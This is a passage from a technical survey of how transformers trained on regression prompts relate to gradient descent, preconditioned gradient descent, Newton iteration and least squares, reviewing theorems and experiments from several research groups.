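The proof relies on two symmetries of the data. Flipping the sign of every label gives an equally likely prompt, so every term that multiplies an odd number of labels averages to zero. Rotating all the inputs also gives an equally likely prompt, so the layer can treat all directions alike and a single number $a$ is enough. The same symmetries hold for many nonlinear tasks, such as those where a randomly initialised neural network produces the labels. Mahankali and colleagues prove that the best layer for these tasks still takes one gradient step on a *linear* regression loss, though possibly with a different step size. This suggests that the gradient step in this setting arises more because the layer is limited than because the task is linear.

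### Uneven inputs and deeper networks

Real inputs rarely vary equally in every direction. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, consider Gaussian inputs with an arbitrary covariance matrix $\Sigma$, standard Gaussian task weights and no label noise. They prove that a single linear attention layer can reach the lowest possible loss with the prediction

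$$\hat y = x^\top \Gamma^{-1} \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i\Big), \qquad \Gamma = \Sigma + \frac{1}{N}\big(\Sigma + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\, I\big) ,$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the input variances. This is one step of preconditioned gradient descent. If $\Sigma$ is the identity, $\Gamma^{-1}$ becomes the number $N/(N+d+1)$, in agreement with the calculation above.

Suppose that two input directions have variances 4 and 1 and that the prompt has 10 demonstrations. The diagonal entries of $\Gamma$ are then 4.9 and 1.6, so the layer multiplies the gradient by about 0.20 and 0.63, whereas the inverse variances are 0.25 and 1. Ahn and colleagues compare the extra term to a regulariser because it shrinks the step when there are few demonstrations, especially along the lower-variance direction. Mahankali and colleagues obtain a slightly different preconditioner, $\Sigma^{-1}$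 with a single step size, because they give the task weights covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, which makes every direction contribute equally to the labels.

Neither preconditioner turns the layer into a least-squares solver, because least squares requires the inverse of each prompt's own $X^\top X/N$, while $\Gamma^{-1}$ is a fixed matrix that depends only on the training distribution and the prompt length.

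The results are much weaker for deeper linear transformers. Ahn and colleagues restrict each layer so that it compares only inputs, through a matrix $A_\ell$, and updates only labels. They prove that every network of this form performs preconditioned gradient descent, one step per layer, whatever its matrices are, so the restriction guarantees gradient descent before any training. For two layers with symmetric $A_\ell$ and standard Gaussian data, they also prove that diagonal matrices attain the lowest loss, which means the network takes two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate. This second theorem only identifies good preconditioners.

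Ahn and colleagues show that, for any number of layers, some networks with $A_\ell$ proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$ have a training-loss gradient arbitrarily close to zero. Such a network may be close to a minimum or to a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some direction. This family may contain no network with a gradient of exactly zero. A similar theorem covers layers that also transform the inputs, and yields GD++ when $\Sigma$ is the identity. Ahn and colleagues prove that the loss can have several critical points (points of zero gradient), and they leave open whether the others also correspond to optimisation methods.

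Their experiments are more encouraging than the theorems. They trained three-layer linear transformers from random matrices on five-dimensional tasks with 20 demonstrations and input variances from 0.0625 to 1. The loss fell almost to zero and the matrices approached $\Sigma^{-1}$ up to scale. In a second experiment, the layers could also transform the inputs. The later layers took larger steps, which makes sense for GD++ because its early layers even out the curvature and so make larger steps safe. Both experiments kept the restrictions on the weights, so they cannot show that an unrestricted network would learn gradient descent.

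### Does training get there?

Training may get stuck before it reaches a lowest-loss solution, because the loss is non-convex even for one linear attention layer. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that this does not happen in the one-layer case under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For the average loss over infinitely many prompts, with the same data as Ahn and colleagues, gradient flow converges to the preconditioned step with $\Gamma^{-1}$. The proof mainly uses an inequality which guarantees that the gradient stays large as long as the loss is above its minimum, so training cannot stall.

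The theorem requires a sufficiently small initialisation in which the matrix that compares inputs is random and symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, a single entry passes the labels through, and every other relevant weight is zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that the zero weights stay at zero throughout training. Such a layer already takes a preconditioned gradient step before training, but with a random preconditioner, and training has to find the right one. Zhang and colleagues leave convergence from other random starting points to future work.

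They also calculate how well the trained layer does on a test prompt whose length $M$ differs from the training length $N$. If the layer divides its sum by $M$, its excess error over the best linear predictor shrinks like $1/M + 1/N^2$. Longer test prompts alone can't remove this excess, because the layer keeps a preconditioner suited to training prompts. For standard Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions without noise, the formulas give the following shares of the initial error.

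| Training demonstrations | Learned step size | Error left on prompts of the same length | Error left on extremely long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.49 | 51% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.66 | 34% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.83 | 17% | 3% |
| 200 | 0.90 | 9.5% | 0.9% |

On very long prompts, a step size of 1 would give the exact answer. A layer trained on 40 demonstrations still uses a step size of 0.66 on these prompts, so it predicts only about two thirds of the correct label.

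Zhang and colleagues then change the test data in three ways. If the labels are noisy, come from unusual task weights or depend nonlinearly on the input, the layer still comes close to the best linear predictor, given long enough prompts in training and testing. It also predicts well on queries from a new distribution if the test prompt is long. On short prompts, a query can point in a direction that no demonstration covers, and the layer then predicts zero. The layer fails when the distribution of all the inputs changes. If every input in the prompt is multiplied by $c$, the prediction is about $c^2$ times the correct label, so doubling the inputs makes the prediction four times too large. Least squares does not make this error, so the trained layer is not doing least squares, even where their predictions are similar.

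Varied training data does not fix this. Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow still reaches the lowest loss when each training prompt has its own randomly chosen input variances. But when the variances come from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the prompts are very long, the average prediction is a third of the correct label. The model uses the same step size for every prompt, and training keeps it small because too large a step causes large errors on prompts with large variances.

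Zhang and colleagues also trained much larger transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on 20-dimensional regression tasks. A model trained on inputs of fixed variance tolerated moderate changes in variance but failed at larger ones. Training on varied inputs helped, but these models still did worse than least squares when the test variances were nine times larger than in training. The larger models did better than the single linear layer, which suggests that they adapt to each prompt's inputs in a way that one fixed step cannot. The one-layer theorem should therefore not be assumed to describe deep softmax transformers.

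### Softmax attention

Ahn and colleagues went slightly beyond linear attention by replacing negative scores with zero, as Bai and colleagues do in their constructions. For one layer with standard Gaussian data and a mild restriction on the weights, the lowest-loss solution has the same structure as for linear attention but a larger step size, 0.96 instead of 0.66 for 40 demonstrations in 20 dimensions. The layer sums only the demonstrations with positive scores, so on any single prompt it resembles a gradient step but doesn't match one exactly.

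With softmax, the number of heads changes which method a layer learns. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer softmax transformers on regression from random initial weights. With two or more heads, the heads split into two groups. The positive group gives more weight to demonstrations similar to the query, while the negative group gives more weight to dissimilar ones and subtracts their labels. The input comparisons had nearly the same strength in every head, and the output weights summed to about zero. Training thus produced something close to the two-head trick that von Oswald and colleagues proposed for imitating linear attention.

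He and colleagues analyse the training dynamics through an approximation to the loss, and show that the groups of heads together approximate what they call debiased gradient descent. The name fits the small-score formula for a pair of opposed heads, which subtracts the average score and so amounts to a gradient step on centred inputs. They also prove that the learned model is nearly Bayes-optimal "up to proportional factor", so a single step may still do worse than ridge regression. A single softmax head instead learns a kernel smoother and has a higher error. Because softmax weights always sum to one, the model adapts to longer prompts without a separate correction for length, which is an advantage over linear attention.

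In *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, Boursier and Boyer (2025) give an argument that works even for one head. On very long prompts, a softmax head computes a weighted average over the whole distribution of tokens, with weights $e^{u^\top z}$ for tokens $z$, where $u$ depends linearly on the query. If the tokens are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, the weighted distribution is also Gaussian, with mean $\Sigma u$ and the same covariance. The head therefore returns the value matrix times $\Sigma u$, which is linear in the query. The argument applies to regression prompts with Gaussian inputs and noise, because each input and its label are jointly Gaussian once the task weights are fixed.

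Prompt length matters because a weighted average can never exceed the largest value in it. If the inputs are single standard Gaussian numbers and the query is 3, the head must weight the demonstrations so that their average input is 3. Among 40 such inputs, the largest is typically only a little above 2, so no choice of weights can produce that average. Boursier and Boyer bound the gap between finite and infinite prompts throughout training. The convergence theorem of Zhang and colleagues then carries over to softmax attention on sufficiently long prompts, including inputs with uneven variances. But the bound shrinks at a rate that depends on the dimension and the layer's weights, so it does not give a simple rule for how long the prompt must be.

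According to Boursier and Boyer, earlier convergence proofs for softmax attention needed restrictive data, inputs with equal variance in every direction, or non-standard training algorithms. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) uses the same near-linearity to study fast convergence with a preconditioned training algorithm, and cites work that replaces the infinite supply of training prompts with a finite sample. These papers still analyse a single attention layer, and their link to linear attention depends on either the Gaussian calculation or a bound on the error of a linear substitute.

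### Classification

Language models choose among a finite set of tokens, so their task is closer to classification than to regression. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) extends the constructions to classification. A linear classifier gives each class a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With zero weights, all $C$ classes have probability $1/C$, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on demonstration $i$ is the error $1/C - y_i$ times the input, where $y_i$ is now a vector with a 1 for the correct class. The $1/C$ term changes every class score by the same amount, which does not affect the probabilities, so it can be dropped. One gradient step then gives the scores $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\, x_i^\top x$, the same sum that linear attention computes in regression. This works only for the first step, because later errors depend on the current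 probabilities, which linear attention alone cannot compute.

For softmax attention, Dragutinović and colleagues assume all inputs have length 1, so the exponential $e^{x_i^\top x/h^2}$ is proportional to a Gaussian function of the distance between $x_i$ and $x$, with width $h$. One step of kernel gradient descent, which trains a linear classifier on the features that correspond to this similarity function, gives class scores proportional to $\sum_i y_i\, e^{x_i^\top x / h^2}$. Softmax attention also divides by the sum of the exponentials. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret this division as a "context-adaptive learning rate", which is smaller when many demonstrations lie near the query.

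That interpretation uses the term "gradient descent" more loosely than usual. Ordinarily, the learning rate is fixed before the query arrives, and the same fitted model is used for every query. Here the step size depends on the query, so each query gets its own model. The same formula describes a kernel smoother, and Dragutinović and colleagues note a resemblance to non-parametric methods, which predict from stored examples without fitting a fixed set of weights.

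They prove that suitable attention weights exist, but their evidence that training finds them is experimental. In their task, five random class vectors divide a sphere into regions, and the transformer sees 100 labelled points. The predictions of trained softmax layers closely matched those of a kernel gradient descent step with fitted width and learning rate. Kernel gradient descent with a constant learning rate was about as accurate but had a higher loss, because it was less confident on easy prompts. Some softmax layers learned a different strategy, attending to the demonstrations farthest from the query and ruling out their labels. This task is more realistic, but the model still trains only on prompts made of labelled examples. The results therefore leave open what a transformer learns from ordinary text, where the loss does not single out such prompts.

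## Transformers trained on linear regression: comparing predictions, weights and internal states

The theorems about training mostly concern a single attention layer, so most knowledge of deeper networks comes from experiments. A typical experiment trains a transformer on random regression problems and compares it with known regression methods. Researchers can compare predictions, weights, or the quantities computed along the way, and a match in each supports a different conclusion. The main experiments date from 2022 and 2023, and later work has narrowed several of their conclusions.

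### A GPT-2-style model close to least squares

Garg and colleagues created the setting that most later papers use. For every prompt, they draw a weight vector and a series of inputs from a 20-dimensional standard Gaussian and compute the labels without noise. Inputs and labels alternate as separate tokens. The model has the GPT-2 architecture, with 12 layers, 8 heads per layer and 9.5 million parameters, and it learns to predict each label from everything before it. They train it for 500,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step.

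The trained model's error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1. Least squares has no error from 20 demonstrations on. One simpler baseline averages the products $y_i x_i$, which is the same as taking one gradient step from zero weights with step size 1. The single-step calculation gives this baseline an error of about 0.52 at 40 demonstrations, or 0.34 with the best step size. A single plain gradient step therefore cannot explain this model's accuracy.

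Memorisation cannot explain the model's accuracy either. The model saw 32 million weight vectors in training, and the best of them would give an error of about 0.2 on a new task. A model trained on only 10,000 different weight vectors was similarly accurate, although the best of those would give an error of about 0.5.

Garg and colleagues also differentiated the transformer's prediction with respect to the query input. For a linear model, this derivative is the weight vector. The measured derivative pointed almost exactly along the true weights or, with fewer than 20 demonstrations, along the part of them that the demonstrations determine.

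Any successfully trained model predicts almost correctly on familiar prompts, so unusual prompts better distinguish the candidate methods. When every demonstration's input had one fixed pattern of signs and the query usually had another, the error at 40 demonstrations was still only 0.004, which rules out prediction from nearest neighbours. With noisy labels, the model's error followed that of least squares, including the rise near 20 demonstrations. But when the inputs varied far more in some directions than in others, the model matched least squares only up to 10 demonstrations, and then its error stopped falling.

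Changes of scale had the largest effect. The errors below are for 40 demonstrations, where the error of least squares is zero throughout.

| Factor | Error with inputs multiplied by the factor | Error with true weights multiplied by the factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.0012 |
| 1/2 | 0.013 | 0.0008 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.0278 |

Garg and colleagues call the model relatively robust to scaled weights, which is fair in absolute terms, but the last column does not fit any standard linear method. Gradient descent from zero weights, ridge regression and least squares all make predictions proportional to the labels. Tripling the true weights triples the labels and these methods' predictions, so their squared error grows at most ninefold, while the model's error grew about 46-fold.

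Garg and colleagues also trained the same architecture on other kinds of task, and it learned them. On linear functions with only three nonzero weights, it did about as well as the Lasso and better than least squares. On random decision trees with 100 demonstrations, its error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program. The match with least squares therefore depends on the training tasks as well as the architecture.

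### One trained layer against one gradient step

Garg and colleagues concluded that their model encodes an effective learning algorithm, but they did not identify it. Von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer with one head, a network small enough to compare directly with a known procedure. Each task has 10 demonstrations with 10-dimensional inputs. The input entries are uniform between −1 and 1, the true regression weights are Gaussian, and the labels have no noise. Each demonstration's input and label share a token, and the query token is $(x, 0)$. The layer starts from small random weights and trains on 2,048 new tasks at every step, and the loss is computed only on the query's prediction.

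The comparison model takes one gradient step from zero weights, with the step size that minimises the average loss over 10,000 tasks. This is a weak regression method. For uniform inputs, the earlier calculation gives a best step size of about 1.5, and a step of that size leaves about half of the initial error, whereas least squares recovers the weights exactly from 10 such demonstrations. If a transformer's predictions match those of the gradient step, they therefore differ from those of least squares.

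On 10,000 new tasks, von Oswald and colleagues measured the distance between the trained transformer's predictions and those of gradient descent. They also measured the angle and distance between the derivatives of the two predictions with respect to the query input. Both predictions are linear in the query, so these derivatives are the weights of the linear models that the two procedures fit to the demonstrations. After training, the two procedures agreed almost perfectly and had the same loss. This held when the researchers varied the input dimension and the number of demonstrations together.

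Because the underlying algorithms could still differ, von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights. To correct for scale, they divided the product $W_K^\top W_Q$ by the mean of its diagonal and multiplied $P W_V$ by the same number. After this correction, the trained matrices visibly matched the construction in Proposition 1, with a near-identity block that compares inputs and a single entry that sets the step size. A layer that averaged the trained and constructed weights had the same loss as either original.

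The weight match is much stronger evidence than matching predictions on a sample of prompts. The two products determine the layer's output on every prompt, so a match rules out a different procedure on untested prompts. The averaging adds little evidence for one layer, since averaging two nearly equal matrices hardly changes them. Comparing weights requires a known construction and a complete account of which weight changes leave the output unchanged, and such an account exists only for very simple networks.

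The first of two further tests outside the layer's training conditions scaled the input range or the true weights, and the layer's loss still equalled that of the gradient step. The layer and the gradient step both did badly on larger inputs. With a step size of 1.5, doubling the input range makes the step overshoot, and the expected error is about five times that of always predicting zero. The layer therefore matches gradient descent even where gradient descent fails, which is better evidence than a match only where both succeed. Scaling the true weights is a weaker test, because any layer whose output is proportional to the labels would scale its predictions in the same way as a gradient step from zero.

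The second test applied the trained layer repeatedly. The layer and gradient descent both diverged quickly, because their step sizes were tuned for a single update. When von Oswald and colleagues multiplied both updates by 0.75, both losses fell steadily over 50 repetitions. With other factors, plain gradient descent was slightly more robust than the trained layer.

The layer also needs enough training tasks to match gradient descent. It did not match when trained on a fixed set of 128 tasks, but the match was almost perfect with more than 2,048. With some random seeds, the loss stayed flat for a long time before suddenly dropping, and adding a second attention head removed this problem.

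### Deeper linear networks and GD++

Trained networks with more than one layer had lower loss than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues first trained a network that applies the same layer twice. Early in training, it agreed well with two steps of gradient descent, but the agreement weakened as its loss fell below that of gradient descent. GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also shrinks the inputs by an amount set by $\gamma$, matched the trained network almost perfectly after they fitted its step size and $\gamma$. GD++ and the trained network had the same loss on rescaled tasks, and averaging the trained weights with those of a GD++ construction left the loss unchanged.

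Their analysis of $\gamma$ shows why training would favour this variant. The change to the inputs turns a curvature $s$ of $X^\top X$ into $s(1 - \gamma s)^2$, which evens out the curvatures if $\gamma$ is suitable. The learned values of $\gamma$ fell as the number of demonstrations rose, because $X^\top X$ is a sum over demonstrations. Combining these values with the smallest and largest curvatures that von Oswald and colleagues report for each prompt length gives the ratios below.

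| Demonstrations | Learned $\gamma$ | Largest curvature over smallest, before | After one GD++ transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.099 | 80 | 16 |
| 50 | 0.056 | 16 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 6.0 | 2.1 |

This gain depends on the prompts resembling the training data. A direction with curvature $1/\gamma$ would disappear from the inputs. With 25 demonstrations, the ratio grows very quickly once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.1, which is only slightly above the learned value. According to the theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a learned preconditioner can be suboptimal or harmful on inputs with a different covariance.

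Von Oswald and colleagues also note that the input transformation resembles the first terms of a series for the inverse of $X^\top X$. Newton iteration also approximates this inverse, so a match with GD++ does not by itself rule out a second-order description of the network.

The next network had five layers, each with its own weights. GD++ matched it almost perfectly when every step had its own step size and its own $\gamma$. This required ten fitted numbers, whereas the matrix products of the five layers contain 1,210 entries, even with tokens of only 11 entries. The loss was close to zero. However, averaging the trained weights with the construction now raised the loss for most random seeds.

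This failure does not prove that the five-layer network uses a different procedure, because two networks with very different weights can compute the same function. For example, the scale of one layer's output can compensate for the scale of the next. Von Oswald and colleagues left a better correction to future work. Without one, the evidence for the deeper networks is again that a simple procedure with few free parameters matches their predictions and derivatives.

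The five-layer network also departed from GD++ on inputs far outside the training range, where agreement was less exact than for shallower networks. For networks with more than two layers, von Oswald and colleagues clipped token values to between −10 and 10 after every layer, both in the transformer and in the gradient descent they compared it with. Clipping made training stable, but it also limits how large either loss can become, so it may explain part of the similarity far from the training range. They report similar results for one layer repeated ten times and for a twelve-layer network with MLPs and four linear heads per layer.

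### Softmax, separate tokens and learned features

Agreement with gradient descent declined as the networks became more like language models. A single softmax layer with one head could not reach the loss of one gradient step, and its fitted linear models aligned poorly with those of gradient descent. A second head greatly improved both the loss and the alignment, but the layer still had trouble matching the loss of the gradient step. When von Oswald and colleagues added the two heads' input-comparison matrices, the off-diagonal entries cancelled because they were almost exactly opposite. Jianliang He and colleagues later found that such opposed heads appear early in training and remain until the end.

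Von Oswald and colleagues found that adding LayerNorm, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size before attention, also lowered accuracy and alignment. On inputs much larger than those in training, though, the network with LayerNorm did better than gradient descent. Their data support only a rough resemblance to gradient descent, for regression with one or two layers, although they conclude that the gradient-based hypothesis can explain in-context learning in the standard architecture.

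They also trained a two-layer network on prompts with inputs and labels in separate tokens. Its loss matched that of one gradient step, not two, and training took about ten times longer. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output for each token came to depend strongly on the next token and hardly at all on the others. This is expected if the first layer joins each input to its label and the second takes the gradient step. The first layer learned to join them only with softmax.

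The nonlinear task was to fit sine waves of random height and phase, with 10 points per prompt. The transformer was an MLP followed by a linear attention layer. The comparison network had the same MLP design and initial weights, but its final layer took an exact gradient step. After training, the two networks computed nearly the same functions, both before and after the step. This supports the idea that gradient descent can operate on learned features, but the evidence comes from a network whose single attention layer comes last and has few other ways to solve the task.

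### Which standard method fits best

Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers with softmax, MLPs and a causal mask on noise-free prompts of 40 demonstrations, usually with 8-dimensional inputs, and tested which textbook method most closely matched the trained models. Their best model had 16 layers, 4 heads and token vectors of length 512.

Researchers have used two measures to compare a trained transformer with a textbook method. The first is the average squared difference between their predictions. The second is the distance between the weights of the linear models they imply. To find the transformer's implied weights, researchers feed it a prompt with many different queries and fit the best linear function to its answers. The second measure is stricter, because two sets of weights can give similar predictions on typical queries and still differ in some direction.

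By both measures, the 16-layer model was very close to least squares, with a squared difference below 0.01 at nearly every prompt length. It was much further from nearest neighbours, from one gradient step on all demonstrations, and from one pass of gradient descent over single demonstrations. Prompts with fewer than 8 demonstrations are the most informative, because different methods then give different weights. On these prompts too, the transformer's predictions agreed with least squares, which gives the shortest weight vector that fits.

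However, comparing implied weights can miss a difference between the transformer and the textbook methods. Akyürek and colleagues checked how well a linear function could fit the transformer's answers to a fixed prompt. The fit was imperfect with fewer than 8 demonstrations and improved as more were added. They conclude that the transformer, unlike every textbook method it resembles, does not choose purely among linear functions.

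With noisy labels, the best match was ridge regression, and the best penalty was always the Bayesian one, as expected of any well-trained model.

The results on model size are more informative about which procedure a model uses, because small models cannot reach the best answer and have to approximate it. Akyürek and colleagues trained models of different depths on noise-free tasks. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though still far from it. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. They call the shifts between these regimes "algorithmic phase transitions".

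The apparent change from gradient descent to ridge regression and then to least squares could reflect one procedure that takes more steps in deeper models, rather than a switch between algorithms. The comparison could not test this, because comparing predictions can only rank the methods included, and these included one gradient step on the whole prompt but not several. A few steps of gradient descent from zero resemble ridge regression. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature $s$, $k$ steps of size $\eta$ recover the fraction $1 - (1 - \eta s)^k$ of the exact solution, and ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ and $N$ examples recovers $s/(s + \lambda/N)$. Both fractions are large for steep directions and small for shallow ones. With $\eta = 0.5$, three steps recover everything at $s = 2$ and 27% at $s = 0.2$, while ridge regression with $\lambda/N = 0.5$ recovers 80% and 29%.

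The models' width was clearer evidence against the closed-form construction, which needs tokens large enough to hold a $d \times d$ matrix. Models came close to ridge regression with token vectors of length 16 for 8-dimensional tasks and 32 for 16-dimensional ones, where the matrix has 256 entries. These small models therefore cannot be running the construction as written. One head per layer was enough at every dimension up to 20.

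### Searching the activations

Akyürek and colleagues trained small models, called probes, to predict the vector $X^\top y$ and the least-squares weights from the activations of a frozen transformer. They trained a separate probe for each layer and number of demonstrations. Each probe averages the activations over the prompt with learned position weights, then applies either a linear map or a small MLP. The task had 4 dimensions.

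The MLP probes recovered both $X^\top y$ and the weights well from the later layers and poorly from the input layer. The vector became recoverable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12. Linear probes did worse, so the network does not store these quantities in the plain form that the constructions use. As a control, Akyürek and colleagues probed a transformer trained on tasks that all have the same weights, so the demonstrations are irrelevant to the answer. The probes had clearly higher errors on this transformer.

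A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, and the poor results at the input layer show that the network has made it more accessible, but the probe cannot show that the network uses it. An MLP probe may also do part of the calculation itself if the activations preserve enough about the demonstrations. The control only partly rules this out, because a network that can ignore the demonstrations may discard them. Testing whether the network uses its stored weights would require changing them in the activations and checking whether the prediction changes accordingly, which Akyürek and colleagues did not do.

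Even a perfect probe for $X^\top y$ and the least-squares weights would not distinguish gradient descent from ridge regression. The vector $X^\top y$ gives the direction of the first gradient step from zero, but it also appears in the closed-form solution, and both methods end at the least-squares weights. Probing for the successive weight estimates of gradient descent, or for the partial inverses of the closed-form program, would distinguish them better. Akyürek and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary.

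### Later tests of the early matches

Later researchers tested whether trained transformers remain close to the textbook methods on prompts that differ from the training data. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) describes a 12-layer transformer trained on problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns. The test problems had larger solutions and targets but the same kind of input matrix. Because the speed of gradient descent depends only on that matrix, a tenfold rescaling would raise its squared error 100-fold, but the transformer's error rose by a factor of about $10^8$. Garg and colleagues saw a milder form of this weakness with tripled weights.

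Two papers from 2026 again study networks small enough to analyse in detail, on regression with least squares as the target. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a small transformer that computes the solution directly, using LayerNorm to divide, and compares it with trained models. One of the trained models appeared not to divide this way, and there was evidence of a further mechanism that the construction lacks. The paper calls the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear", although its networks may have been too shallow to run enough gradient steps to compete with the direct solution. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), training with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero produced models that mainly used the constructed solution, though that solution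 did not fully explain them.

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) compares methods by their vulnerability to attack. The attacker alters one or more demonstrations to force a chosen prediction. One is enough against a single linear attention layer, because the prediction is a weighted sum of labels and the attacker can solve for the label that gives the desired total. In the worked example, where the layer predicts 0.3, changing the first label from 1 to about 16.7 makes it predict 5. If a GPT-2-style model used the same procedure, the altered prompt should cause the same error.

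Attacks on the linear layer failed to transfer to GPT-2-style models trained on 20-dimensional tasks with 40 demonstrations, and attacks transferred poorly between those models and least squares. Anwar et al. argue that these results call into question the earlier conclusions of Garg et al. and Akyürek et al. Attacks transferred readily between small transformers but poorly between larger ones that differed only in their random seed, even though the larger ones predicted equally well on ordinary prompts. Trained transformers may therefore not all learn the same algorithm, and a careful analysis of one large model may not apply to another.

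The attacks test behaviour on prompts that training did not cover, on which two networks could differ even if they run similar procedures on ordinary prompts. Anwar and colleagues compared the transformers only with a single gradient step and with exact least squares. A 12-layer model would probably differ from one gradient step anyway, so their results do not rule out many steps of preconditioned gradient descent, or Newton iteration.

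## Tests that separate gradient descent from other regression methods

Gradient descent, Newton iteration and closed-form solvers all end at the same answer, so researchers look at two other differences. Some methods need far fewer steps than others, and the standard methods have exact properties that should hold on every prompt, including prompts unlike the training data.

### Why speed is informative

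Let $S = X^\top X$. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature of $S$, $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$, and is about 6.9 in the worked example. Gradient descent updates the weights by

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - c\,(S w_t - X^\top y), \qquad c = \eta/N .$$

Each step of gradient descent with step size $c$ multiplies the remaining error along a direction of curvature $s$ by $1 - cs$. The step size must be small enough to keep the error from growing in the steepest direction, so $c$ is around $1/s_{\max}$. Along the shallowest direction the factor is then $1 - 1/\kappa$, where $\kappa = s_{\max}/s_{\min}$, so the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to $\kappa$.

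Newton iteration instead refines an estimate $M_k$ of the inverse of $S$:

$$M_0 = \alpha S, \qquad M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y .$$

If $m$ is the value of $M_k$ along a direction with curvature $s$, the remaining error in that direction is $1 - sm$. A Newton iteration replaces $m$ with $2m - sm^2$, which squares the error, since $1 - s(2m - sm^2) = (1 - sm)^2$. After $k$ iterations the error is $(1 - \alpha s^2)^{2^k}$, while after $t$ gradient steps it is $(1 - cs)^t$. Each further Newton iteration therefore doubles the number of gradient steps needed to reach the same error.

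The table gives the number of steps needed to reduce the error along the shallowest direction to one part in 10,000, with $c = 1/s_{\max}$ and $\alpha = 1/s_{\max}^2$.

| Condition number | Gradient steps | Newton iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88 | 10 |
| 100 | 917 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 9,206 | 24 |

In the worked example, Newton iteration starts slowly and still predicts 0.36 after three iterations. After six, seven, eight and nine iterations it predicts −0.59, −0.90, −0.993 and −0.99997. Gradient descent with the earlier step size of 0.6 needs about 11, 23, 45 and 91 steps to reach the same predictions.

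*Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) points out that if each layer takes one gradient step, a transformer needs a number of layers proportional to the condition number $\kappa$. Random regression prompts can also be poorly conditioned. For 40 standard Gaussian demonstrations in 20 dimensions, the usual large-sample formula gives a $\kappa$ of about 34, and $\kappa$ is much higher with only slightly more than 20 demonstrations.

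### Counting Newton iterations in a GPT-2-style model

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, used this difference in speed to identify a trained model's method. They trained a GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers and 8 heads per layer exactly as Garg and colleagues had, on noise-free tasks with 20 dimensions and up to 40 demonstrations. They then froze the model and trained a new readout, the final map from activations to a prediction, for each layer. This gave them twelve predictions for every prompt, one per layer, to compare with the successive steps of an iterative method.

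For each layer, they found the number of steps at which a method's errors on a prompt best matched the layer's errors, measured by cosine similarity. The best-matching number of Newton iterations was 2, 5, 8, 10 and 14 for layers 3 to 7 and about 20 for layer 9, a steady rise of roughly three per layer. The best-matching number of gradient steps was about 50 at layer 6, 200 at layer 7, 400 at layer 8 and 900 at layer 9. The last layers changed little because the model had nearly reached least squares. A 24-layer model converged at a similar rate.

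The pattern across layers is more informative than the similarity scores. Overall, the transformer's errors had a similarity of 0.991 with Newton iteration and 0.957 with gradient descent, which is not a wide gap. Many of these errors come from prompts with fewer than 20 demonstrations, where even least squares is wrong, and any method that approaches the minimum-norm solution shares them. At layer 9, the similarity to gradient descent changes only in the third decimal place between 650 and 1,300 steps, so the estimate of 900 steps is very rough. But whatever the exact counts, the number of matching gradient steps grows too fast from layer to layer for each layer to be taking just one.

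Fu and colleagues then made the problem harder for gradient descent. They drew inputs with a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half, and chose new directions at random for every prompt. The transformer's performance still matched about 21 Newton iterations, as it had on ordinary inputs, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The random directions also rule out a fixed preconditioner, such as the one Ahn and colleagues derived for a single layer. No fixed matrix can correct for a covariance that changes with each prompt, so a model that does well here has to work out the correction from the demonstrations.

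BFGS, which estimates the inverse curvature from successive gradients, also matched the layers at a steady rate, so Fu and colleagues claim only that transformers approximate *some* second-order method, without identifying which one. Conjugate gradient, which uses gradients but chooses its directions more cleverly, fell behind the transformer. Its best match was about 12 steps at layer 7 and more than 20 at layer 8. This comparison is the most informative for the gradient descent hypothesis, because plain gradient descent can't reach a lower loss on the demonstrations than conjugate gradient in the same number of steps, whatever step sizes it uses. Plain gradient descent with one well-tuned step per layer therefore falls short too, though by a much smaller margin than the comparison with a fixed step size suggests.

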